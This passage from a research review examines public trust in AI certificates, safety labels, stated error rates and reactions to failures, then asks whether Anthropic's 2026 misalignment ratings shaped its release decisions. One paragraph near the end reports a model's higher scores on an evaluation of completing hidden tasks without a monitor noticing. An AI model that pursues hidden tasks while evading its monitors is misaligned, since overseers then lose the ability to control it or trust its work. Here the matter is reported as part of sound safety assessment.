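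People also care what an AI system is accurate about. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested how people responded to an AI lie detector that was right either 54% or 89% of the time, and varied how confident it appeared. People wrongly rejected its confident accusations of lying. They may have reasonably wanted stronger evidence before calling somebody a liar. A single accuracy figure doesn't help them decide whether to believe an accusation, because it doesn't separate false accusations from missed lies.

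People show even less tolerance in surveys about catastrophic risk. Noetel reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Respondents can ask for high standards without giving anything up, so a question that posed a trade-off is more informative. Half of the participants would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

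The certainty effect could explain these refusals too, but people who refused may have been thinking of their grandchildren, which would not be a mistake about probability. If the catastrophe killed everyone, someone with 40 years left to live would lose 0.4 years on average and gain 20. The offer is excellent by this calculation, but it leaves out everyone who would never be born and assumes that one person may accept the risk for everyone else.

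## How people read certificates and safety labels

People who see a certificate have to guess what somebody checked and decide whether to believe the checker, though they don't have to interpret a probability. Researchers usually study this by describing an AI system to people, with or without a label, and asking how much they would trust it. Results are mixed on whether a label makes any difference.

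### Experiments with and without a label

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss certificate for digital services, and rated the same two uses again as if the AI had earned it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8 points for high-stakes uses and 5 points for low-stakes ones. On average, people still trusted high-stakes AI with the label less than low-stakes AI without it.

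The foundation behind the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, but the researchers otherwise worked independently. A bigger weakness is that people who rate the same thing before and after hearing about a label can easily guess what the researchers hope to find.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by having separate groups judge the labelled and unlabelled systems. The researchers invented a program, MyJob, that decides which job applicants get an interview. Among 128 people, those who saw MyJob with a simple "trustworthy AI" label rated its competence 0.95 points higher on a seven-point scale. In a repeat with 232 people, the same label raised the rating by 2.06 points. The researchers then asked 846 people, nearly all in Britain, to judge either MyJob or a music recommender, this time with a fuller label. With the label, average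 trust in the system's competence was 5.06 rather than 4.27, and average intention to use the system was 4.04 rather than 3.40.

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, got a different result in a preregistered online study. Seals on AI systems generally did not affect people's trust, and increased it only if people trusted the institution that issued the seal.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Rise in trust, as a share of the scale |
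|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | 302 in Switzerland | Same people, before and after learning of the label | 9% for high stakes, 7% for low stakes |
| de Almeida and colleagues | 128, mostly in Germany | Separate groups, simple label | 16% |
| de Almeida and colleagues | 232, mostly in Germany | Separate groups, simple label | 34% |
| de Almeida and colleagues | 846, mostly in Britain | Separate groups, fuller label | 13% |
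| Wischnewski and colleagues | Online participants | Effect of trust seals | None in general, but a rise among people who trusted the issuer |

The 34% figure is hard to rely on. It and the 16% figure come from the same label, the same imaginary program and the same method of recruiting people, through social media and direct messages. The difference between them is too large to be explained by chance, so the effect probably depends a lot on who takes part. The British sample was much larger and more like the general population, so 13% is the best guide of the three.

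Even that figure may be too high for ordinary products. Everyone in the British experiment read that some AI systems hold a certificate for trustworthy AI, and people who judged an unlabelled system read that it "has not received a certification label". Real products rarely announce that they lack a label. Some of the 13% may therefore be a penalty for systems explicitly described as uncertified.

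The programs were also imaginary, so they had no true failure rate. The experiments can show that a label raises trust, but not that it brings trust closer to what a system deserves, because a label might have raised trust in a dangerous chatbot just as much.

### Why the results differ

People favor labels more when asked about them in general than when judging a particular product. In the Swiss survey, 81% preferred to use an AI with a label, and 71% would more readily accept its decisions, but their ratings of the uses they had picked rose by only 5 to 9 points with a label. A company that asks customers whether they would value a certificate will therefore probably get too encouraging an answer. This difference doesn't explain why the studies disagree, though, because de Almeida and colleagues asked about particular programs and found larger effects.

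The amount of explanation may matter more. People in the British experiment read that a panel of experts had verified the labelled program against criteria proposed by advisers to the European Commission. Anyone who believed this had good reason to trust the program more. A patient who notices a small badge on the medical chatbot's home page gets no such explanation.

Stakes look important in the Swiss survey, where the label added more trust to high-stakes uses and 63% of people wanted it more for those uses. But trust in the high-stakes uses also had further to rise. The share of the distance to full trust that the label closed was almost the same:

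high stakes: 9.12/(100 − 49.37) ≈ 18%

low stakes: 6.57/(100 − 66.72) ≈ 20%

Measured this way, the survey's results match those of the British experiment, in which the label worked about equally well for job applications and music. But neither study put anyone at real risk. People who judged MyJob rated the personal consequences at only 4.3 out of 7, and they might read a label differently if a real job were at stake.

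Trust in the issuer is a better explanation. The issuer doesn't have to be familiar, since de Almeida and colleagues got their results with an unnamed foundation. But they described it as a specialist in assessing AI, so people had little reason to doubt it. Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024), in *Why So Skeptical?*, make a similar criticism of older research on web seals, the badges that online shops and services display. Those studies often used well-known seals and introduced them positively, which made a good result more likely.

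Lins and colleagues looked for harmful effects of seals in their own experiment with 757 people. People who found a seal unreliable, or its issuer hard to believe, became sceptical of it. They tended to think the website's owner was trying to manipulate them, and they mistrusted the owner and felt less protected. Such doubts can be justified. The US Federal Trade Commission fined TRUSTe, a well-known issuer of privacy seals, $200,000 because it had let more than 1,000 websites display its seal without properly checking them.

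People who trust an issuer may also be more trusting in general, so the issuer's reputation might not explain all of the increase that Wischnewski and colleagues found. Stronger evidence would come from an experiment that showed two groups the same seal, attributed to a respected issuer for one group and a doubtful issuer for the other.

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) summarises another explanation, Wischnewski and colleagues' theory of a "trust tipping point". According to this theory, labels help most when people trust a system moderately. A label adds little when they already trust the system, and can't win their trust when they strongly distrust it. The positive results fit the theory, because average trust without a label was near the middle of the scale for MyJob, the music recommender and the high-stakes uses in Switzerland. But they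 support it only weakly, because these studies didn't include a system that nearly everyone trusted or nearly everyone feared.

### Certification as a shortcut

Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), a report for the British government, describes focus groups with 35 people, who each attended two sessions a week apart. Participants seldom asked whether a product was safe before using it. Instead they relied on a familiar brand, a friend's recommendation, a professional-looking website or a certification symbol. They assumed that somebody tested the products and had little interest in the details. For most of them, knowing that an AI product had a certificate was enough.

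But people's reactions depended on what the AI was used for. They would unlock a phone with their face without knowing about any checks. For self-driving cars, knowing about the checks wasn't enough, and many wanted to see other people use the cars first. This fits the tipping-point theory, although group discussions with 35 people can't show how common each reaction is.

Waiting for others to go first is a natural precaution, but passengers learn little about rare failures this way. By the rule of three, 1,000 independent rides without an injury show only that the injury rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. Passengers could learn much more from a good test report, but they would have to trust whoever wrote it.

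### The expectation gap

One woman in the British focus groups said she wouldn't use a website without a padlock symbol because "it's not secure". The padlock has traditionally meant that the connection is encrypted, but a fraudulent shop can have an encrypted connection too. Auditors use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public thinks a check covers and what it covers. For example, a shop's seal might cover business practices such as how it handles card details, but a customer could easily take it to mean that the goods are well made.

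Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people to look for gaps between what the Digital Trust Label covers and what people expected it to cover. They compared the two for each of the label's four headings, which together contain 35 criteria.

| Heading on the label | Example of a criterion | People whose expectations it matched |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Encrypts data while sending it | 11 of 12 |
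| Data protection | Takes responsibility for managing data properly | 9 of 12 |
| Reliability | Keeps the service running | 8 of 12 |
| Fair user interaction | Does not use data to charge some users more | 2 of 12 |

The third heading could be the most dangerous one on a medical chatbot. A patient might reasonably think that a "reliable" chatbot gives correct answers, when the maker has only shown that it rarely goes offline. Some interviewees noticed that the label contained no measure of accuracy and worried that it could encourage "blind trust". In the larger survey, only 55% agreed that the label dealt with their concerns about AI.

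People may also take a label as evidence that a system has good intentions. De Almeida and colleagues asked whether people agreed with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being". In the British experiment, the label raised average agreement with statements about the system's goodwill and integrity from 3.75 to 4.69, a larger rise than for statements about its competence. An expert panel might check whether a hiring program treats applicants equally, but it cannot certify that the program cares about them.

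The wording of a label might encourage this. Some philosophers argue that it is irrational to trust a machine, because it has no goodwill towards anyone. They would rather call it "reliable", which refers only to performance. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) compared the two words in a study of 478 people. Half read guidelines for "trustworthy AI" and half read guidelines for "reliable AI". Everyone then read about AI that helps drivers plan routes, park and steer.

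Whether people read "trustworthy" or "reliable" made no clear difference to how much they blamed the AI, how confident they would feel using it, how capable they thought it was or whether they intended to use it. Those who read "trustworthy" expected the AI to be easier to use and more benevolent, but these were the only two differences among 12 measures. If the words had no effect and the measures were independent, then at the usual 5% standard, two or more differences would still appear by chance about 12% of the time. The study also had no group that read neither word, so it can't show what effect "reliable" has on its own, and both words might raise confidence by the same amount.

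*Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, the AI consultancy OwnYourAI's summary of a 2026 study, describes interviews with 15 experts and 15 lay users. The lay users saw certification as a clear sign that they could trust a system, while the experts wanted to know how rigorous the certification process was. To prevent fraud, the experts favoured technical measures such as cryptographic labels, while the lay users wanted strict laws and penalties.

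Lay users and experts also disagreed about how often to repeat the checks. Lay users preferred an annual review, perhaps because it resembles a car inspection, while experts wanted checks whenever the system changes. The experts have the better case, because after a faulty update, patients could rely on a chatbot for months before an annual review found the problem.

Both groups wanted stricter rules for high-risk systems, including mandatory certification and tests in real conditions. In medicine, the experts wanted assessors to evaluate the doctor and the AI together. An accurate system can still harm patients if doctors misread its advice, and a certificate for the software alone would not cover this risk.

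### Who people want as the issuer

When Scharowski and colleagues asked an open question about who should award AI labels, 49% of the Swiss respondents named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. Blösser and Weihrauch (2023), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, found the same order of approval in an online experiment covering four kinds of AI decision, with the government first, non-profit bodies second and commercial ones last. In the interviews that OwnYourAI summarises, only one lay user supported private companies in this role.

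Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, measured how much the issuer matters compared with other features of a certificate. In conjoint experiments, 203 people in Germany judged imaginary certificates that differed in several ways at once, and the researchers calculated how much each feature affected the judgements. The issuer had the largest effect on how trustworthy the AI seemed. The criteria and the frequency of checks had moderate effects, while self-certification and a code of conduct had almost none.

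In the same experiments, people put more trust in a certificate for the AI application itself than in one for how a company develops or manages AI when the use was high-risk. This preference is sensible, and it counts against using an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers a management system, to reassure patients about a chatbot. For low-risk uses, though, people found certificates for management systems the most convincing. People could express these preferences because the experiments described each certificate, but badges seldom include such a description.

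People in the British focus groups thought the organisation doing the checks mattered as much as the process, and wanted it to be both independent and expert. But Blösser and Weihrauch cite researchers who favour self-declaration because governments often lack the expertise to assess AI and can't keep up with it. The issuer the public prefers might therefore be more independent than a company but worse at finding faults. The Swiss, German and British preferences may not hold in countries where people trust their government less.

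People seldom get the issuer they want. The UK AI Security Institute tests models but refuses to certify them, and a private firm issued Anthropic's management certificate. Blösser and Weihrauch cite HireVue, a maker of hiring software, which the commercial auditor ORCAA certified in 2020. If the conjoint results are right, a company that pays a little-known firm for a rigorous audit may gain less trust than one with a superficial certificate from a government agency.

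People who work with AI are less united on whether companies should certify themselves. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, most of them software developers or engineers, and found mixed opinions. The issuer's credibility still strongly influenced their trust. Five of the practitioners had previously worked with at least one of the researchers, so the sample is not neutral.

### Labels with grades and measurements

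A pass-or-fail label doesn't show how easily a product passed. A missing label may mean that the product failed or that its maker never applied. A label with several grades could solve part of this problem.

In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people (average age 27) an imaginary smart fridge and voice assistant. Labels rated each product's data security and privacy as low, intermediate or high. Trust rose and anxiety fell with each higher rating, so people distinguished between the levels. Written labels produced more trust than graphical ones, but people would pay a larger premium for a better rating when the label was graphical.

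Before seeing any labels, people trusted the products about as much as they later trusted those with the intermediate grade. Pfeuffer concludes that they gave the products credit without evidence. They may instead not have known how much to trust them. Their average ratings were 9.8 and 10.8 on a scale that goes up to 20, roughly what someone with no opinion might choose.

Either way, the result is a problem for voluntary labels. If people assume that an unlabelled product is average, the maker of a poor product is better off without a label than with a low grade. Only the better products would then carry labels, and buyers would have no warning about the worst. A legal duty to display the grade, like the European Union's for energy labels on washing machines, would prevent this.

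Fischer and colleagues showed their practitioners labels modelled on those energy labels. Each label rated the quality of an image-recognition model's predictions and the resources the model used. One practitioner said it was like shopping for a washing machine, and another said it helped them reach a decision immediately. Others misunderstood parts of the label or wanted to choose what it displayed. The practitioners also began to pay more attention to energy use. The researchers welcomed this, but it shows how easily a label can direct attention. A label that graded the medical chatbot on speed and energy, but not on dangerous answers, could lead a hospital to buy the wrong chatbot.

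In the experiment with 232 people, de Almeida and colleagues also tried a label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. It raised trust in MyJob's competence by about half a point more than the simple label did. Some extra trust was reasonable, because the list gave people a better idea of what the assessors had looked at. But the list contained no results, so a program that barely met the requirements would have had the same list as one that far exceeded them.

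For the medical chatbot, a graded label could use the upper bound on its rate of dangerous answers. Grade A might require a bound below 1 in 100,000, grade B below 1 in 10,000 and grade C below 1 in 1,000. A hospital could then tell a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in 1,500 from one that does so once in 150,000, if the makers had tested both enough. Two chatbots just either side of a grade boundary would still look more different than they are, so the label should also include the measured rate and the scope.

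### What a label does to products without one

A label on one product can also change how people see its competitors. Everyone in the British experiment judged a second, unlabelled system, either a university admissions program or a television series recommender. de Almeida and colleagues found that people who had also judged a labelled system trusted the second system's competence less than people who had seen no label (an average of 3.92 against 4.21). They were also less inclined to use it (3.03 against 3.32). Belief in the system's goodwill didn't clearly differ between the groups.

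The drop is about 5% of the scale, much smaller than the gain for the labelled product. People had again read an explicit statement that the second system had no certificate, and on a real website they might not notice that it was missing. But a missing certificate is easy to see when buyers compare products side by side, as hospitals do.

It is fair for an unlabelled product to lose trust in this way if it failed a check or its maker avoided one, but not if the maker couldn't afford to apply. According to Lins and colleagues, a web seal usually costs between $2,500 and $75,000 a year, and a thorough audit of an AI system can cost far more. A small company could therefore lose customers to a larger rival whose certified chatbot gives dangerous answers more often than its own.

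## Certificates, proofs and numbers compared before and after a failure

A certificate that raises trust in a chatbot could make patients feel more let down when the chatbot gives its first dangerous answer. An expectation violation is the gap a user notices between what a claim led them to expect and what the system did, and the wording of the claim should affect its size. Hospital staff who read "1 dangerous answer in 1,000" know that failures will happen, while staff who read "certified safe" may expect none. To test this, researchers have to show people a claim and then a failure, and few studies have done both.

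### A certificate, a proof or neither

Tausch and colleagues' study of an automated financial adviser is the closest direct comparison. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it an online bank's adviser should invest. Each person got one of four advisers at random. Three were versions of an AI called FinBot, and the fourth was a bank employee called Holger Müller.

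| Adviser | What participants read about the assurance | What they read that it did not ensure |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | Nothing | Nothing |
| Certified AI | TÜV, a well-known German testing body, had checked that FinBot met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes | That FinBot functions correctly |
| Verified AI | A mathematical proof ensured that FinBot reliably delivers the results it should | Standards and appropriate processes in FinBot's work |
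| Certified human | The bank's advisers had standard training and an external audit | That the advisers work correctly in general |

The last column discloses far more than an ordinary safety badge does. But the proof covered only one stated property, so describing it as "formal guarantees for its correct functioning" was an overstatement.

The adviser then asked about the participant's finances and preferences and offered a mix of government bonds, property funds, shares and cryptocurrencies. Any money left over would go into an account where it would lose value to inflation and charges.

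| Adviser | Trust (1–5) | Feeling of understanding the adviser (1–5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified AI | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Verified AI | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Tausch and colleagues predicted that trust in the AI would be lowest without any assurance, higher with a certificate and highest with a proof. Average trust differed slightly in the opposite direction, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Ratings of how dependable the AI seemed were almost identical too.

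The proof made people more confident that they understood the AI adviser, compared with people whose adviser came with no assurance. The questions measured only how confident people were that they knew how the adviser worked and what its limits were. Since the proof contained little information about either, some of that confidence was probably unfounded.

The median investment was €15,000 higher with the proof than with the other two AI advisers, but the proof may have influenced very few people. Participants favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few people changing their minds could move the median from one popular sum to another. The verified group had 133 people, so its median was the 67th largest sum. If exactly 67 people had invested €50,000 or less, the median would have been at most €50,000. If one of them had chosen €80,000 instead, the median would have risen to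 the next sum above €50,000 that anyone chose, perhaps €60,000 or €65,000.

The average is a steadier measure, and the average sum for the verified AI was only €4,300 higher than for the AI without assurance. Individual sums varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about €3,000 lower to €12,000 higher. A test that ranks all the sums instead of averaging them gave a p-value of 0.417, which means that if the assurances had no effect, about 42% of such studies would still find differences at least this large.

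Tausch and colleagues nevertheless see strong hints of an effect in the medians, and suggest that assurance might influence people's behavior without their noticing. Chance is a simpler explanation. People who trusted their adviser more invested more, and differences in trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the amounts invested. If a proof had led people to invest much more, it would therefore probably have raised their trust as well.

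The study doesn't prove that assurance is useless, since an extra €12,000 would matter a great deal to a bank. Nobody's own money was at stake, and the researchers explained formal verification only briefly. Wischnewski and colleagues found in their earlier study of seals that people wanted verification most but understood verification seals least. The sentence on what each assurance did not ensure may also have reduced its appeal. A further group that read about the proof without that sentence would have shown how much it mattered.

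### After a gain or a loss

The participants then imagined that five years had passed. Half read that their adviser had made 10% a year, which would turn €50,000 into about €80,500. The other half read that it had lost 3% a year, which would leave about €42,900. Both texts mentioned the state of the market and the adviser's strategy.

The result affected opinions far more than any assurance had. On a seven-point scale, people rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. Someone who reads about a gain will trust the adviser more than someone who reads about a loss about 81% of the time. A gain or loss is a poor way to judge an adviser, because it also depends on the market and luck.

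The evidence doesn't support Tausch and colleagues' further prediction that a loss would damage trust more when the adviser had stronger assurance. The fall in trust varied among the four advisers (p = 0.038), but that comparison includes the human, and no two advisers clearly differed. Trust in Müller started highest and may have fallen most. The effect of a loss on mistrust and dependability did not clearly differ by type of adviser.

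However, the test had little chance of finding a moderate backlash, because only 60 to 73 people per adviser read about a loss. A study with groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and will often miss smaller ones.

The loss also didn't contradict either assurance, because neither a check of FinBot's processes nor a proof that it follows clients' preferences guarantees a profit. The study would have tested the proof more strongly if FinBot had put a cautious client's savings into cryptocurrency. Participants who remembered the sentence about what their assurance did not ensure had even less reason to feel misled by a loss.

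### A certified system that makes mistakes

Poor advice from the system itself is a better test than a bad market. Wischnewski, Scharmann, Ridder and Krämer ran an experiment of this kind. The profile page *Dr. Magdalena Wischnewski* at RC Trust, a German research centre, lists it among the papers of CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, and OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises the results. The 644 participants used an AI that identified bacterial infestations. The AI came with or without a certificate, and its reliability varied.

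Before anyone used the AI, average trust was 3.53 with the certificate and 3.19 without it. Vigilance, or how carefully people felt they should watch the AI, was 3.67 with the certificate and 3.87 without it. Lower vigilance is reasonable if the certified system makes fewer mistakes. If it doesn't, users are more likely to miss its errors.

Once people had used the AI, its reliability was the strongest predictor of their trust and vigilance, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either. But when the AI performed badly, the certificate hurt trust indirectly. People who had read about the certificate reported a larger gap between what they expected and what they got, and a larger gap went with lower trust.

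Tausch and colleagues had looked for this backlash and not found it. The mistakes in this experiment were clearly the AI's own, which may explain why the results differ. The evidence for the last step is weaker because researchers can decide who sees a certificate but not who feels disappointed. People who disliked the AI for other reasons might have reported both a large gap and low trust.

When the AI was unreliable, people with the certificate also followed its correct advice more often. OwnYourAI presents this as more appropriate reliance, but it could also mean that they followed more of the AI's advice in general, right or wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 60 cases out of 100, and users who can't tell good advice from bad follow 70% of it. They accept 42 correct answers and 28 wrong ones. If they follow 80% after seeing a certificate, they accept 48 correct answers and 32 wrong ones.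 To show that a certificate improves judgement, researchers would also have to find that users reject wrong advice at least as often as before.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports an experiment on people working with robots in which severe failures reduced trust more than mild ones. Trust also fell more sharply when the previous failure had been mild than when it had been severe. The researchers suggest that a mild failure leads people to expect later ones to be mild too. A chatbot that has made only harmless mistakes for a year might therefore lose a lot of trust with its first dangerous answer, whether or not it has a certificate.

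In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people an AI that sorted 14 images and wrongly flagged at most one harmless image as dangerous. The AI was right 13 times out of 14 for everyone who saw a mistake, but their trust depended on how serious the mistake was and when it came. The researchers warn that a company could arrange a system's outputs to finish on a success. They note that earlier studies of robots had conflicting results on whether early or late failures reduce trust more.

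### A range of numbers, followed by bad news

None of these experiments tested a stated failure rate, which developers might fear would put users off from the start. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians gave an average trust rating of 4.65 to an AI aid that displayed its performance figures and 4.95 to a version that displayed the Centor score, an established checklist for strep throat. This difference seems to support that fear. But trust did not differ significantly among the three AI versions, two of which gave explanations instead of performance figures, so the clinicians may have preferred the familiar checklist.

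The best evidence on numbers before and after bad news comes from vaccine research. In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns surveyed 2,165 people in Britain on 22 December 2020, during the country's first COVID-19 vaccinations. They asked everyone to imagine being offered a vaccine, and 1,627 of them then read the manufacturer's figures for either its safety or its effectiveness.

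| | Safety | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | Serious side effects in 2 out of 10,000 people | 90% |
| Range | 1 to 6 out of 10,000 | 83% to 97% |
| Later update | 6 out of 10,000 | 83% |

A third of these people saw only the first estimate, a third also saw the range, and a third saw the range with an explanation of why nobody could be more exact. After answering some questions about themselves, most of them read an update from the manufacturer, supposedly written a few months later. The new figure was always at the bad end of the range.

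At first, the range didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to have the vaccine, and they thought it just as effective. The only clear drawback was that the vaccine seemed less safe, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, and this happened only when the explanation accompanied the range. The safety explanation mentioned that volunteers might develop side effects later, which gave people something new to worry about.

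After the bad news, people who had seen a range were less surprised.

| What people saw at first | Safety update "about as expected" | Effectiveness update "about as expected" |
|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | 36% | 11% |
| Estimate and range | 46% | 30% |
| Estimate, range and explanation | 48% | 32% |

They were also more willing to have the vaccine than people who had seen only the 90% estimate. The benefit was similar for safety, but not quite statistically significant. Everyone now had the same updated figure in both cases, so those who had seen only the single estimate probably held the earlier overconfidence against the manufacturer.

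The protection was limited. Of the people who had seen the effectiveness range without the explanation, 61% still said the vaccine was less effective than they had expected, even though 83% was one of the numbers they had read. The range also did little to maintain their ratings of the vaccine's safety or effectiveness, even though the update concerned these more directly than their willingness to have it. The benefit therefore looks less secure than it would if the range had helped on all the measures.

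### How far the vaccine result applies to AI

A developer rating its own chatbot is in much the same position as this manufacturer, which did itself little harm by giving a range, at least among people who were mostly keen to be vaccinated.

But the bad news in the vaccine example was another statistic, whereas someone who follows a chatbot's dangerous advice is personally harmed and may not care that the published range allowed for it. The vaccine figures also stayed within their range, but an AI system's failure rate can leave its range as soon as the developer updates the software. A range that proves too narrow might damage trust more than a wrong single estimate would, because the developer would also have been wrong about its own uncertainty.

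A range could also reduce trust by drawing attention to errors. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of gig drivers who used AI estimates in their work, started from this hypothesis. Its researchers expected drivers who matched or beat the estimate to trust the AI's performance more than those who fell short. Unlike someone reading about a vaccine, a driver can repeatedly compare estimates with results.

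Numbers can also make bad news too easy to ignore. In the safety update, the rate of serious side effects tripled from 2 to 6 in 10,000, yet over a third of the people who had seen only the first estimate said the new figure was about what they expected. Stedtnitz and colleagues suspect that both figures seemed tiny.

A number lets users judge whether a failure contradicts the claim. Suppose hospital staff read that at most 1 in 1,000 of a chatbot's answers is dangerous, and they check 200 answers at random. Even if the claim is true, the chance of finding at least one dangerous answer could be as high as 18%, so finding one wouldn't be very surprising. The chance of finding two or more is under 2%, so two would be a good reason to doubt the claim. "Certified safe" doesn't allow this calculation, so the staff have to decide for themselves whether one failure is bad luck or a sign that the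 certificate is worthless.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given one group a probability and another a certificate for the same AI system, then shown both groups a failure. A few studies come close. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 American patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat, and varied the watch's stated accuracy and regulatory approval independently. High accuracy, approval, a doctor's oversight and an advantage over usual care each made patients 14% to 19% more likely to trust the watch.

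The experiment shows that both numbers and certificates matter to patients, but the apparent draw between them doesn't show which would work better alone, because the two comparisons were different. For accuracy, patients compared a good figure with a worse one, while for approval they compared a label that mentioned it with one that didn't. The patients also never saw the watch make a mistake. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 3,000 Americans, likewise varied performance and governance together in descriptions of medical AI.

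To fill the gap, researchers could have people identify skin conditions in photographs with an AI's help, and pay them for correct answers so that mistakes cost them money. Everyone would use the same AI but read different claims about it.

| Group | Claim |
|---|---|
| No claim | None |
| Number | An independent laboratory found 2 errors per 100 photographs |
| Number and range | The same, with a likely range of 1 to 4 errors per 100 |
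| Certificate | The same laboratory has certified the AI as reliable |
| Certificate with its limit | The same laboratory has certified that the AI makes at most 4 errors per 100 |

The last group is important because a plain certificate contains less information than a number. Without that group, nobody could tell whether a difference in people's reactions came from the form of the claim or from the missing information. The laboratory has to be the same throughout because people care so much about who issues a certificate.

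Each person would then judge 50 photographs, in which the AI made no errors, one error or six. One error fits all the claims. Six errors would have a chance below 2% at a rate of 4 per 100, so they would be good evidence against the claims that give a figure. The errors would have to be equally serious and come at the same points for every group, since severity and timing also affect trust.

The main result would be the difference between two falls in trust:

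(trust after no errors − trust after six errors, with the certificate) − (the same difference, with the number)

A positive result would mean that errors damaged trust more when people had read about a certificate. Detecting such a difference takes many people, because it combines the random variation of four groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ standard deviations at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

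n = 4 × (2.8/δ)²

people. For a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, that is about 350 people per group, or roughly 5,200 for all fifteen combinations of claim and errors. The groups that read about a loss in the financial adviser study were about a fifth of that size.

Researchers should also ask people to estimate the AI's error rate before and after using it, and record separately how often they accept correct and wrong answers. A claim can lead people to keep trusting a system that doesn't deserve it. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021) describes an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which seeing a machine make errors made people distrust it more, unless they had an explanation of why it might err. The explanations also led people to rely on the machine when they shouldn't have. In the proposed experiment, people with calibrated trust would hardly change their behaviour after one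 error in 50 photographs, but would start checking the AI's answers after six errors.

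## Effects on release, purchase and legal liability

Most of the experiments on trust measured opinions about imaginary products. Safety claims also precede real decisions, such as whether a company releases a model, a hospital buys it or a state sues, but they don't necessarily affect those decisions. Showing that a claim made a difference requires working out what would have happened if the claim had been different.

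### Anthropic's Model 2

In an August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" and disclosed Model 2, a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it had no plans to release. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was just one of its exploratory versions, although the OECD's summary connected the model's disclosure to the higher rating.

The rest of the evidence fits Anthropic's explanation better. Its staff were using Model 2 "heavily" for coding and data generation. Anthropic claims in its report that catastrophic harm from misalignment is more likely to come from use of its models inside the company than from customers' use. Withholding Model 2 from customers would therefore do little to reduce the danger that the rating describes. If misalignment had worried Anthropic enough to block a release, it would have had even more reason to stop its own staff from using the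 model.

Anthropic's other decisions in 2026 don't follow the ratings either.

| Model | Misalignment rating | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Very low | Selected organisations |
| Model 2 (August) | Low | Anthropic's staff |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Low | Vetted customers |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | Low | Anyone |

The model with the best rating was kept from the general public, while one with a worse rating went on general sale. The last two rows describe the same model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

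Misuse also explains the limits on Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) quoted a leaked draft in which Anthropic warned that the model was far ahead of others at cyberattacks and said the company planned to give defenders a head start. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that the company expected to offer models of this kind to all customers because it had made "swift progress" on safeguards. Those safeguards are meant to stop misuse by hackers, which the misalignment rating doesn't cover.

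Anthropic also released a model despite less reassuring evidence about misalignment. On LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as Mythos Preview. Anthropic argued that the stronger monitor it now used partly made up for this, kept the rating at "low" and released the model. That judgement may have been sound, but a rating that can stay the same after a large change in one of the main pieces of evidence can't do much to control releases.

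Capability thresholds don't fully determine Anthropic's decisions either. The company put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers for cyber risk, but added safeguards because the model was getting closer to the upper one. thezvi expects developers to behave like this, treating an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold. He also expects them to find a way around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

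A rating could still influence a release without outsiders noticing. If Anthropic's staff expected to have to publish "medium", they might add safeguards until they could honestly write "low", and the public would see only the final rating. Drafts and meeting minutes could reveal this. OpenAI's decision to slow the release of Astra over its possible cyber capabilities is better evidence that an assessment can affect what a company does.

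Reporting a higher risk might even help a company commercially, because saying that a technology is dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Lü (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, interprets the August report as a signal to investors, ahead of an expected share listing, that Anthropic's models were still the most advanced. Lü offers no evidence that investors took it that way.

### A permit that stopped a service

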